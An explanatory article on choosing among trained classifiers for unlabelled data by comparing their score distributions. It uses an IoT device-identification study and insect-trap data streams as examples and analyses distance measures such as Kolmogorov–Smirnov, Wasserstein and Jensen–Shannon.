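# Choosing a classifier for unlabelled data by comparing its score distributions

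## What is the problem, and how does choosing by score distributions work?

Label-free model selection is the task of choosing, among several trained classifiers, the one that will make the fewest mistakes on new data that nobody has labelled. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the label is the correct class. Developers normally compare classifiers by counting their errors on labelled examples, but they cannot do this when a classifier has to work in a new place that has plenty of data and no labels. One proposal is to run every candidate on the new data, look at the scores it attaches to its predictions, and deploy the candidate whose scores look most like those it gave where it was trained.

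In *Dynamic Inference from IoT Traffic Flows under Concept Drifts*, Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues (2023) consider an internet provider that wants to warn customers about insecure cameras, plugs and speakers, so it needs to know which devices each home contains. Software on the home router could identify them, but every customer would have to take part, so the provider uses flow records collected outside the home. A flow record summarises a connection (the number and size of its packets and the time between them) and leaves out its contents. A classifier takes one flow record and returns one of 24 device types. To get labelled data for training, the provider can offer a few subscribers a discount or set up its own test homes, but it cannot do either for the thousands of other homes on its network.

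The researchers built a small version of this with 12 real homes in Japan, each with its own set of the same 24 devices. The same devices produced different traffic in different homes. Pashamokhtari's doctoral thesis, *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (2023), which contains the same study, lists firmware updates, changed settings, users' habits and the mix of connected devices among the causes. In one home, the classifier trained on that home's data reached an accuracy of 0.87, while none of the eleven from other homes exceeded 0.72.

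Each of these homes is an *environment*, a setting that produces data with its own distribution. A hospital or a season can also be an environment. An environment is *seen* if the developers trained on labelled data from it, and *unseen* otherwise.

### Three ways for data to change

Write X for the input, Y for the label and P(X, Y) for the probability of meeting the two together. This probability splits in two ways:

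P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models of student learning, groups shifts in the data by which factor changes.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

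In **label shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) opens with the example of an epidemic, in which many more people have the disease but its symptoms don't change.

In **concept shift**, P(Y | X) itself changes. Suppose a firmware update makes a smart plug send the kind of traffic that only a light bulb used to send. The same flow record now has a different correct label. According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, this is perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a classifier estimates.

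Researchers in this field use terms loosely. Pashamokhtari and colleagues call any change in the distribution of the data "concept drift", so the term in their paper's title does not mean that the homes they studied differ by concept shift in the narrow sense. Real homes probably differ in several ways at once. For example, a household that streams a lot of video will produce more records from its media player, and those records will differ from the ones other households produce.

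### Why old accuracy is a poor guide

The usual way to choose a classifier is to hold back some labelled data from training, test the candidates on it and keep the most accurate. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the labelled data by rotating the held-back part so that every example serves as test data once. Both methods assume that the held-back data resembles the data the classifier will be used on.

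Volpi and colleagues show with a few lines of algebra what goes wrong under label shift. Take a classifier for two classes, sick and healthy. Let *tpr* be the share of sick people it classifies correctly, *tnr* the share of healthy people it classifies correctly, and *p* the share of sick people in the population. Then

accuracy = tpr · p + tnr · (1 − p)

Label shift does not change tpr or tnr, because the symptoms within each group stay the same. It changes only p, and accuracy changes with p unless tpr and tnr are equal.

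A change in prevalence affects some classifiers more than others, so it can change which one is the most accurate. In an invented example, classifier A has a tpr of 0.70 and a tnr of 0.95, while classifier B has 0.90 for both. When 5% of people are sick, as in the old data, A has an accuracy of about 0.94 and B of 0.90, so anyone validating on that data would keep A. When 40% are sick, A falls to 0.85 and B stays at 0.90. B is more accurate whenever prevalence is above 20%, but the old accuracy figures don't reveal this.

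*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that, under real shifts, accuracy on the old and new distributions has sometimes had a strong linear correlation, sometimes no correlation, and sometimes a negative one. Accuracy on the old data may therefore be a good guide, but the person choosing a classifier cannot tell from that data whether it is.

The most direct way to choose a classifier is to validate each candidate on the new data, but this requires labels. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) formally defines the goal as finding, from a finite set of candidates g₁, …, gₘ, the one with the smallest expected loss ℓ(g(x), y) for inputs x from the new distribution. The loss compares the prediction g(x) with the label y, so it can't be calculated from unlabelled data, however much there is. A provider can collect a million flow records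 from a new home, run five classifiers on them, and see exactly where they disagree without learning which of them is right.

Most research on changed data modifies the model to suit the new environment. Researchers are still working on the separate question of how to choose among finished models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this question for medical images, with labelled data from one source and unlabelled images from another.

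### One model per home, or one for all

The provider first has to decide which candidate models to train. With labelled data from five homes, for example, it can train five *per-environment models*, one on each home's data, or a single *pooled model* on all the data. Pashamokhtari and colleagues call these "contextualized" and "global" models, respectively.

A per-environment model can fit the peculiarities of its home closely, which helps if the new home shares them. The close fit is also a weakness, because the model will learn some accidents of that household's data. The models are easy to maintain, since when labelled data arrive from a sixth home, the provider only has to train one more small model. But the provider then has to choose a model for every unseen home, and each wrong choice reduces accuracy.

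With the pooled model, the provider does not have to make this decision. The model is trained on more varied data, and the provider can apply it to any home straight away. But the provider has to retrain it on the whole collection whenever new labelled data come in, and one model has to fit households whose data may conflict. More variety also does not guarantee a better model, particularly if the data are noisy.

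Only experiments can show which effect is larger. In the twelve homes, the pooled model did better on average than even the per-environment models that the researchers had picked with the help of the true labels. A selection rule has to pick without those labels, so it is hard for any such rule to beat the pooled model.

### What a score is

A *score* is the number, here between 0 and 1, that a classifier attaches to its predicted class. A higher score means more confidence. The classifiers in the twelve-home study are random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. If nearly all the trees predict "camera", the score for "camera" is close to 1.

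A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the classifier has good *calibration*, which means that its scores agree with its accuracy. For two classes, *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual of the widely used programming library scikit-learn, explains that about 80% of the examples given a value close to 0.8 should belong to the positive class. With more than two classes, there are several versions of calibration. The version that fits the scores discussed here considers only the class with the highest probability, and *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) lists it as "confidence-calibration".

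A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily a good one. Shaker and Hüllermeier give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 60% chance of a home win before every match, whoever is playing. If home teams win 60% of the time, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but of very little use.

A classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when the distribution changes. For example, a model can keep giving scores of 0.9 in a home where it is right half the time. If calibration did carry over to a new environment, each candidate's average score on the new data would equal its accuracy there, and one could deploy the candidate with the highest average.

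### The rule, step by step

The score-distance rule compares each classifier's scores on the new data with its scores in the environment it comes from. The version by Pashamokhtari and colleagues works as follows.

1. Train the candidates: one classifier mᵢ on the labelled data of each seen environment i.
2. Collect the *reference distribution* dᵢ of each candidate by cross-validation. Split the data of environment i into ten parts, train on nine of them, record the scores on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the tenth once. All the recorded scores together make up dᵢ.
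3. Run every candidate on the unlabelled data of the new environment u and record its scores, which form the distribution dᵢ,ᵤ.
4. For each candidate, measure the distance Δ(dᵢ,ᵤ, dᵢ) between its scores on the new data and its own reference. Several distance measures are available, and the study tries four.
5. Deploy the candidate with the smallest distance.

Steps 1 and 2 train classifiers, so they need labels, but only from the seen environments. Steps 3 to 5 need no labels, so the provider can repeat them as often as it likes. The researchers also test a version that chooses a classifier again each day. It uses a sliding window of data because some homes produce too few flow records in a day for a meaningful choice.

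Step 4 chooses the model whose scores have changed least between its own home and the new one, regardless of how confident the model is. Suppose that model A gives a score above 0.9 to 80% of the held-out records from its own home, and model B does so for 50% of those from its own. In the new home, the shares are 55% for A and 48% for B. A is still the more confident of the two, but the rule selects B for deployment because its share has fallen by only 2 points, while A's has fallen by 25.

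The idea is older than the twelve-home study. *Unsupervised Context Switch for Classification Tasks on Data Streams with Recurrent Concepts* (dos Reis, Maletzke and Batista, 2018) proposed storing a limited number of classifiers and identifying the most suitable one without labels as conditions change. One application was identifying insect species using wing-beat data from field sensors, where labels may arrive very late. The twelve-home study modelled its method directly on a companion paper, *Classifying and Counting with Recurrent Contexts* (Reis, Maletzke and colleagues, 2018). Batista co-authored all three papers.

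### Why the reference needs held-out data

Step 2 scores only records that the classifier has not trained on, because its scores on its training data would be too high to serve as a reference. This takes longer than running the finished classifier over the training data.

Random forests show the effect clearly. Each tree grows on a random draw that contains about 63% of the training examples (*Simulation of complex data structures for planning of studies*), and it usually keeps splitting until its final groups are tiny. Well over half of the trees have therefore used any given training example's label, and many will return it. In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) describe the result as "spikes of probability" around training cases. They trained a forest to distinguish five types of ovarian tumour and measured how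 often it could pick out the patient with a given type from a group of five, one of each type. Guessing would score 0.20. The forest scored 0.97 on its training data and 0.56 on other patients from the same study, whereas a plain regression model scored 0.52 on both.

The gap appears even within a single forest. *Storms prediction* (2008) compares each training example's score from the whole forest with its score from only the trees that were not trained on it. The whole-forest scores look almost perfect, while the others look much worse.

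If the reference scores were inflated, every new environment would seem far away, and so would fresh data from the environment where the candidate was trained. Worse, the distances would partly measure how tightly each candidate had fitted its training data. The rule would then tend to favour the candidate with the loosest fit, which has little to do with how well it suits the new environment.

Cross-validation removes this problem but leaves a smaller one. The study's reference scores come from the first 30 days of recording, and its test data come from the next 17. All twelve models lost accuracy between the two periods even in their own homes, by about 13% on average. The distance between a model's reference scores and its scores in a new home therefore reflects both the change of home and the passage of time.

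### Why scores and not inputs

A more direct way to find the seen home that most resembles the new one is to compare the flow records themselves and use the model from the home with the closest match. Pashamokhtari and colleagues decided against this because of the number of dimensions. Each flow record has 28 features, of which 22 measure activity, such as packet counts and payload sizes in each direction, and 6 are yes-or-no entries for the protocol.

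Comparing distributions is much harder with 22 features than with one. For a single feature, one can divide its range into ten bins and compare how full they are in each home. With 22 features, ten bins for each give 10²² combinations, and the whole study has only about 6.3 million records, so nearly every combination would be empty in both homes. Comparing the features one at a time avoids this, but it misses differences in how they combine, which may well help distinguish device types. Statistical tests for comparing distributions also tend to work best on one variable, and each further feature adds computation.

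Some methods do work with the inputs. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks under distribution shift, uses two that give more weight to the old labelled examples that are more typical of the new environment. Both have to estimate how much more probable each input is in the new data than in the old, and both assume covariate shift.

A score is one number however many features go into it, so ten bins are enough to describe its distribution, and a few thousand flow records easily fill them. The classifier already computes scores to make its predictions, so the extra work for a provider with thousands of homes is running a few models instead of one and comparing a few histograms.

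## Why might a familiar score distribution point to the right model?

The score-distance rule rests on three inferences. If a model's scores on the new data are distributed like its reference scores, the new data probably resemble the data from the model's own environment. If so, the model should be about as accurate as it was there. The model whose scores have changed least should therefore be the best one to deploy. Each inference needs an assumption, and the assumption behind the last is the hardest to defend.

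### From scores to data

A finished classifier always gives the same score to the same input, so identical sets of flow records produce identical histograms. If two histograms differ by more than chance allows, the inputs must have changed. (The ten forests behind the reference scores differ slightly from the finished one, which blurs this a little.)

Different datasets can produce similar scores, because a classifier can give different inputs the same score. It may give 0.9 to a camera's records in one home and to a speaker's records in another. Anyone who infers similar data from similar scores assumes that changes that affect accuracy also affect the scores.

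Comparing scores discards detail about the inputs, which also has an advantage. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a study of fish behaviour, where a statistical test will pick up any lasting change in water temperature, even one too small to affect the fish. Comparing inputs would treat this as a new environment, while comparing scores would ignore it if the classifier's outputs stayed the same.

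### From data to accuracy

Similar inputs give similar accuracy if there is no concept shift, meaning that the relation from input to label stays the same. If a(x) is the probability that the classifier is right about input x, then accuracy is the average of a(x) over all the inputs. If 5% of the records in a new home are of an unfamiliar kind and the other 95% are distributed as before, the unfamiliar records can move the average by at most 0.05, because a(x) lies between 0 and 1.

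This limit no longer applies under concept shift, which changes a(x) itself. Souza and colleagues point out that if P(Y | X) changes while P(X) does not, the unlabelled data have the same distribution before and after. For example, if a firmware update swapped the traffic of smart plugs and light bulbs in a home with equal amounts of both, every score histogram would stay the same.

### From the smallest change to the best model

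A model's accuracy in the new environment is its accuracy in the original environment plus the change between the two. The distance between its score distributions in the two environments is at best an estimate of the size of that change. Choosing the model with the smallest distance therefore assumes that the candidates are about equally accurate in the original environment, or at least that they differ less in that accuracy than in how much of it they lose.

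The rule can fail badly with a football forecaster who gives the home team a 60% chance before every match. The scores are 0.6 in every league and season, so their distance from the reference is always zero. The rule would prefer this forecaster to any rival whose scores depend on the match and whose score distribution shifts even slightly.

### What calibration would guarantee

In one case the scores do put a firm limit on how much accuracy can change. Suppose that a classifier is calibrated both at home and in the new environment. Write S for the score of a prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration means that

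P(C = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score s. Averaging both sides over all the predictions gives

accuracy = E[C] = E[S]

where E stands for the average. Accuracy equals the mean score in both environments, so it changes by exactly as much as the mean score does.

The *Wasserstein distance* W limits how far apart the two means can be. Picture each score distribution as a heap of sand spread along the line from 0 to 1. W is the least work that turns one heap into the other, if moving a share of the sand costs that share times the distance it travels. When all the sand travels in the same direction, the mean moves by exactly W. When some goes up and some goes down, the movements partly cancel in the mean, but each still adds to the cost. So

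|new accuracy − home accuracy| = |new mean score − home mean score| ≤ W

Take three invented candidates, A, B and C. On held-out data from home, each gives half its predictions a score of 0.9 and half a score of 0.7, and each has an accuracy of 0.80. All three are also calibrated in the new environment, where their scores look like this:

| Candidate | Scores in the new environment | Distance W | Mean score and accuracy |
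|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% at 0.9, 70% at 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| B | 70% at 0.9, 30% at 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| C | all at 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For A, a fifth of the scores have dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, which gives a distance of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and accuracy has fallen by the same amount. For B, a fifth have risen from 0.7 to 0.9, which gives the same distance because distance has no sign. The rule therefore cannot separate A from B, although B is eight points more accurate. It ranks C last, even though C has lost no accuracy and does better than A.

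Penalising a rise in confidence is defensible because a classifier may become more confident for bad reasons on strange data. But this defence assumes that the scores no longer track accuracy, which the guarantee requires them to do.

The guarantee also doesn't account for a model's starting accuracy. Suppose D has an accuracy of 0.70 in the home environment and a distance of 0.01, while E has an accuracy of 0.95 and a distance of 0.05. If both models are calibrated in both environments, D's new accuracy must lie between 0.69 and 0.71, and E's between 0.90 and 1.00. The rule selects D, even though its new accuracy is at least 19 points lower than E's.

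The developers could easily fix this by subtracting each candidate's distance from its home accuracy, which they know from cross-validation. That gives the lowest accuracy each candidate could have, which is 0.69 for D and 0.90 for E. But anyone who trusts the assumption behind the guarantee doesn't need a lower limit or distances, and can deploy the candidate with the highest mean score, which is B in the table.

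### The part that needs labels

Nobody can check calibration in a new home without labels. How much depends on the missing check becomes clear if we write b for a model's overconfidence, its mean score minus its accuracy. Then, without any assumption about calibration,

|change in accuracy| ≤ W + |change in b|

The unlabelled data supply W, and the held-out data supply b at home. Nothing in the unlabelled data supplies b in the new home.

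The inequality relaxes the requirement somewhat. A model that is overconfident by 0.10 in both environments has the same guarantee as a calibrated one, because its b is the same in both. But if candidate A were right only half the time in the new environment, its b would rise from 0 to 0.26 and its accuracy would fall by 0.30, even though the distance would still be 0.04. Every label-free method has to make some assumption here, because the same unlabelled records are compatible with many different sets of labels.

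### Conditions that come back

Picking a stored model by comparing distributions comes from research on data streams, where it is more likely to work than among homes. A data stream is a sequence of observations that keeps arriving, such as a sensor's readings. The conditions that produce the readings change, and often they change back. *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams* (Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for this situation. Its plainest example is the seasons. In another example, a model had to estimate air quality from neighbouring sensors without data on wind, traffic or heating, so it had to adapt as these hidden conditions came and went.

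If winter data will return, it makes sense to keep the winter model. Someone then has to notice that winter is back, and in many applications no labels arrive after deployment to help, a situation researchers call "extreme verification latency". Dos Reis and colleagues designed their 2018 method for this situation, assuming that developers can collect labelled data for each condition beforehand. Their method uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to identify the stored model that suits the current condition. For scores between 0 and 1, this gap is never smaller than W, so the calibration guarantee also holds for it, but more loosely. The group's companion method from the same year also lets the class proportions vary.

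The approach was motivated by a trap that recognises flying insects. FAPESP's *Unsupervised Context Detection of Streaming Data For Classification*, a Brazilian research funder's summary of dos Reis's doctoral project, explains why the approach suits the trap. Many things influence how insects fly, including the availability of food and water, which is hard to measure. But a few variables usually cause most of the change, and for wing beats the main one is temperature. Researchers can set the temperature in a laboratory chamber and record as much labelled data as they like at each level. Once the trap is outdoors, identifying the species of each passing insect is too expensive to do at scale.

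Dos Reis (2020) objects in his thesis, *Non-stationary and unpredictable data distributions in classification and quantification*, that many methods for changing data rely on assumptions too strong for real applications. Recurrence is also an assumption, but developers can partly ensure it holds by recording data under the conditions they expect.

### How much the right insect model is worth

Souza and colleagues, who include dos Reis, describe the sensor and measure how much a perfect choice of model would help. An infrared light bounces between two mirrors, and an insect flying through it casts a flickering shadow for a few tenths of a second. The flicker contains the wing-beat frequency and its harmonics. Over about three months, the researchers recorded about a million passages by insects in chambers at 20°C to 40°C. Each collector held a single species, so the researchers knew the label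 of every passage without inspecting it.

The first comparison used the wing-beat frequencies of female *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex quinquefasciatus* mosquitoes, with 2,500 passages per species at each of six temperatures. The two species' distributions overlapped by 36% when all temperatures were combined, by an average of 23% within a single temperature, and by only 5% at 34°C. The same frequency can indicate one species on a cool day and the other on a warm day, so a model that does not take temperature into account cannot be the best fit for every temperature.

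The researchers then trained random forests on 33 features of the signal, one forest for each temperature and one on all the data. The percentages of correct predictions, from cross-validation, were:

| Temperature (°C) | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forest per temperature | 86 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 92 | 98 | 90 |
| One pooled forest | 66 | 81 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 84 |

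The separate forests do six points better on average, but more than half of that difference comes from 24°C alone. At 28°C the pooled forest does as well as the separate one. The pooled model did better in the twelve homes, but there each model was tested on a home it had no training data from, whereas each separate insect forest was tested at the temperature it was trained on.

Choosing a forest could gain at most six points here, because the comparison assigns every passage to the forest for its true temperature. A method that has to guess the temperature will sometimes pick the wrong forest. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong forest classifies 60% of passages correctly. If the method picks the right forest with probability q, its average accuracy is 0.90q + 0.60(1 − q), which exceeds the pooled forest's 0.84 only when q is above 0.8.

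Souza and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison as a general check. Before deployment, developers with labelled data from several conditions can train one model per condition and another on the pooled data. If the separate models do no better than the pooled model even under their own conditions, there is little reason to build a method for choosing among them.

A trap with a thermometer could also pick its model by temperature. Gomes, Sousa and Menasalvas (2012), in *Tracking recurrent concepts using context*, noted that few methods for recurring conditions used such contextual information. Comparing distributions makes most sense when nobody can measure the condition that matters, or when nobody knows which one it is.

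### Recognising a condition from the inputs

Older methods for recurring conditions often compared the inputs themselves. Gonçalves Júnior (2013), in *Multivariate non-parametric statistical tests to reuse classifiers in recurring concept drifting environments*, describes a framework called RCD that stores a sample of the training data with each classifier. When conditions change, RCD uses all the features together to test whether the new data and a stored sample could come from the same distribution. If they could, it reuses the old classifier. Otherwise it trains a new one and stores that too.

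On real datasets, RCD's accuracy was close to that of the best competing method on each. Gonçalves Júnior tried two statistical tests, and the one based on nearest neighbours ran faster than the Cramér test and gave better results on average. To reduce computing time, the thesis also presents a version that runs the tests in parallel, which helped most when the stored samples were large and the tests were frequent.

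Some stream methods already use confidence scores for this purpose. Gunasekara and colleagues describe ESCR, a 2021 method that watches for a significant change in a classifier's confidence. It then compares two sets of confidence scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, to judge whether an old condition has returned. ESCR did better than RCD on some synthetic datasets but poorly on data with irrelevant attributes. This is a little surprising, since scores are supposed to be insensitive to irrelevant changes. But ESCR also clusters the data, so the scores may not be the cause of the poor results.

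Other systems learn how to choose a model instead of relying on a fixed distance. *Recurrent concepts in data streams classification* describes one that learns where each of its old models applies and can then use unlabelled examples to recognise when an earlier condition has returned.

### Why an exact return is the easy case

Suppose that winter comes back exactly as it was. The new data then have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels as the winter model's training data. The model's scores match their reference apart from sampling noise, and its accuracy and calibration are unchanged. It is probably also the best of the stored models for this data, because it was trained on data just like it. The assumptions that looked doubtful for a new home all hold for this one candidate, so the only remaining task is to identify it.

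The method can still fail if the summer model happens to give winter data a score histogram similar to the one it gives summer data, because it is then hard to tell which model is right for the data. More data reduces sampling noise, so the winter model's distance will shrink towards zero, but this doesn't help if the summer model's distance is also close to zero.

A home that nobody has collected labels from is a new setting, so no candidate is expected to have a distance of zero. The rule has to compare, say, 0.05 for one model with 0.06 for another, and that gap may reflect only a difference in how the two models' scores react to the same change in traffic.

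Real streams fall somewhere in between. Gunasekara and colleagues distinguish between conditions that return in full, those that return only in part, and those that change a little each time. In the twelve-home study, returning to the same household did not bring back exactly the same conditions either, since the models lost accuracy there within weeks.

Streams have a further advantage because their conditions come in an order. The GraphPool method, also in the survey by Gunasekara and colleagues, records how often each condition follows each of the others and uses this when it predicts. *Recurring Drift Detection and Model Selection-Based Ensemble Classification for Data Streams* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines the divergence between distributions with a weight based on each model's time stamp. An internet provider has no such sequence to use when a new customer signs up.

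Conditions that have never occurred before are a problem even for streams, and dos Reis's doctoral project aimed to handle them. RCD can train a new classifier for an unfamiliar condition, but this requires labels. The score-distance rule deploys the candidate with the smallest distance, even when all the distances are large. A provider could set a maximum distance and use the pooled model whenever no candidate falls below it, but choosing that maximum well would again require labelled data from several homes.

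## How is the distance between two score distributions measured?

The score-distance rule needs a formula for the distance between two sets of scores, and the choice of formula can change which model the rule selects. Pashamokhtari and colleagues tried four formulas: Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Wasserstein (which they call Kantorovich–Rubinstein), Jensen–Shannon and Epps–Singleton.

An invented example shows how far the distance measures can disagree. Candidates A and B both gave every prediction a score of 0.98 in their own homes. In the new home, all of A's scores are 0.93. Nine in ten of B's scores are still 0.98, and the rest have fallen to 0.18.

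| Measure | Distance for A | Distance for B | Model selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1 | 0.10 | B |
| Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.08 | A |
| Jensen–Shannon (ten bins, base-2 logarithms) | 0 | 0.23 | A |

Epps–Singleton is missing because it does not work on scores with so little spread.

### The largest gap

For any value x, let F(x) be the share of a candidate's reference scores that are at or below x, and G(x) the same share for its scores on the new data. Each of these cumulative distributions is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

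KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|, taken over all x

At x = 0.95, none of A's reference scores are at or below x, but all of its new scores are, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. For B, the gap is 0.1 everywhere between 0.18 and 0.98, because a tenth of its scores have dropped past all those values.

This distance depends on how many scores cross a value, not how far they move. A's distance would still be 1 if its scores had fallen to 0.979, or to 0.10. This matters for random forests, whose scores often cluster near 1. Suppose a forest has 100 trees with one vote each. If half the records lose one vote and drop from 1.00 to 0.99, the distance is 0.5, although the forest is almost as confident as before.

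The measure also responds weakly to differences at the ends of a distribution. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a paper on validating AI in physics, notes that it is most sensitive near the centre. A classifier's least confident predictions are at the low end, and a small group of them can increase the distance by no more than the group's share of the data. The Anderson–Darling test gives the ends more weight, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), but the twelve-home study did not use it.

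### The area between the curves

The Wasserstein distance, described earlier as the work of moving a heap of sand, is also the area between the same two curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The documentation for *wasserstein_distance*, a function in the common scientific programming library SciPy, gives both descriptions. For A, the gap is 1 over a width of 0.05, so the area is 0.05. For B, the gap is 0.1 over a width of 0.8, so the area is 0.08.

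If two sets contain the same number of scores, W can be found without drawing curves. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) explains that it is enough to sort both sets, pair their scores in order, and average the absolute differences within the pairs.

If A and B are calibrated in both homes, A's accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.93 and B's falls to 0.90, the new average of its scores. Choosing by Wasserstein distance therefore gives the better model, A, while choosing by Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gives B.

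But W depends on the scale of the scores, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a copy of A moves each of its 24 class probabilities halfway towards 1/24. The class with the highest probability stays the same, so the copy makes the same predictions as A. Its scores are half as far apart, though, so its W is 0.025 instead of 0.05, and the rule would choose it over A. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1 for both models, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the largest gap unchanged.

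W also does not distinguish between many scores moving a little and a few moving a lot. If one in sixteen of A's scores had dropped by 0.8 and the rest had stayed the same, A's distance would again be 0.05.

Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, connect these two measures to several others, including the energy distance. For single numbers such as scores, the energy distance is twice the area under the squared gap between the two curves. Squaring makes small gaps count for less, so the energy distance is 0.10 for A and 0.016 for B. It would therefore select B, which means the three measures disagree about which model to choose.

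### Counting scores in bins

Jensen–Shannon starts from histograms. Pashamokhtari and colleagues divided the scores into ten bins of width 0.1. Let P(i) be the share of reference scores in bin i, Q(i) the share of new scores, and M(i) the average of the two. The distance is

JS = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / M(i) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits needed to record each score's bin using a code designed for M when the scores follow P. Comparing P directly with Q would fail whenever a bin contains scores in one histogram but not the other, because the ratio would involve division by zero. Using M avoids this because M is above zero wherever P or Q is.

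For B, all the reference scores are in the top bin, while the new scores are split 0.9 and 0.1 between the top bin and the one from 0.1 to 0.2. M is therefore 0.95 and 0.05. The two divergences are

D(P‖M) = log₂(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.074

D(Q‖M) = 0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.95) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.05) ≈ 0.030

Their average is 0.052, and its square root is about 0.23. With natural logarithms, the default in SciPy's *jensenshannon*, the result is 0.19. Changing the base multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it doesn't change which model is closest.

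The choice of bins can change which classifier the rule selects. A's distance is 0 only because 0.98 and 0.93 lie in the same bin. If its scores had fallen by the same amount from 0.93 to 0.88, they would have crossed the boundary at 0.9 and the distance would be 1, the maximum. With bins of width 0.05, the original drop also crosses a boundary. A's distance is then 1 while B's stays at 0.23, so the rule selects B.

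Once a score leaves its bin, the distance does not depend on which bin it moves to. B's distance would be the same if its low scores were 0.88 instead of 0.18.

Ten bins also give little detail where most of the scores lie. Pashamokhtari and colleagues plot only scores above 0.7 because most scores fall there, so about three bins describe most of the data. The shares in those three bins add up to nearly 1, so the histogram holds little more information than two numbers. Shifts between 0.90 and 1.00, where a forest's confident predictions lie, do not change it. The researchers also accept a prediction only if its score exceeds the average score of correct predictions of that class in training. If they applied these thresholds before comparing the scores, they removed much of the low end as well.

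One could choose the boundaries so that each bin holds a tenth of the reference scores, which would make the bins narrower where scores are concentrated. One could also avoid bins. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), a study of heart images from different datasets, used histograms for its Jensen–Shannon figures but calculated Wasserstein distances directly from the observed values.

The Hellinger distance is a further option, which *Wireless Dataset Similarity* (2026) lists alongside Jensen–Shannon, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov:

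H = (1/√2) · √( Σ ( √P(i) − √Q(i) )² )

It needs no logarithms and always lies between 0 and 1. With the same ten bins it gives 0 for A and 0.23 for B, almost the same as Jensen–Shannon, and it has the same problem with bin boundaries. *Wireless Dataset Similarity* cautions that the formulas alone do not fully explain which distances work, especially when the distances are meant to track a model's performance.

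### Winding the scores around a circle

The Epps–Singleton statistic compares the *characteristic functions* of the two sets of scores. *Nonparametric testing of distributions* (Goerg and Kaiser, 2009) repeats a geometric description of these functions, in which the number line winds around a circle at a given speed and each score lands somewhere on the circle. The centre of mass of the scores is the characteristic function's value at that speed. If two distributions are identical, their centres coincide at every speed.

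A centre has two coordinates, the average of cos(tx) and the average of sin(tx) over all scores x, where t is the speed. The test uses two speeds, 0.4/σ and 0.8/σ. Here σ is half the interquartile range, the width of the range that holds the middle half of the scores. Two coordinates at two speeds make four numbers for each set of scores. Let d be the difference between the four reference numbers and the four new ones. Then

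ES = (n₁ + n₂) · dᵀ Ω⁺ d

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reference and new scores, Ω is an estimate of how much d would vary by chance (scaled up by n₁ + n₂), and Ω⁺ is its generalised inverse. In effect, the statistic measures the difference in units of its own expected noise.

Epps and Singleton, who invented the test, suggested the values 0.4 and 0.8 based on simulations that compared 30 samples from nine families of distributions, such as the normal and the Poisson. Pashamokhtari and colleagues adopted these values. They work well for detecting differences in general, but nobody tuned them to rank classifiers.

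The statistic compares the distributions at only two speeds, so it cannot detect differences that don't show at either. If σ is 0.02, the first winding goes once around the circle for every 0.314 of score, and the second for every 0.157. A score that drops by 0.314 therefore lands in the same place on both circles. If a few scores did this and σ stayed the same, the statistic would not change, though this is unlikely in real data.

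The formula doesn't work for the invented example. More than half of B's scores are identical, so σ is zero and the speeds are infinite. A's scores don't vary within either set, so there is no noise to compare the difference with.

### Why more reference data looks like more distance

A more practical problem is that the Epps–Singleton statistic grows with the amount of data. Writing S₁ and S₂ for the covariances of the four numbers within each set, one can rearrange the formula as

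ES = dᵀ ( S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ )⁺ d

If the two covariances are similar, this is roughly n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times a quantity that doesn't depend on sample size. All candidates score the same new records, so n₂ is the same for each, but n₁ depends on how much labelled data each candidate's own home produced.

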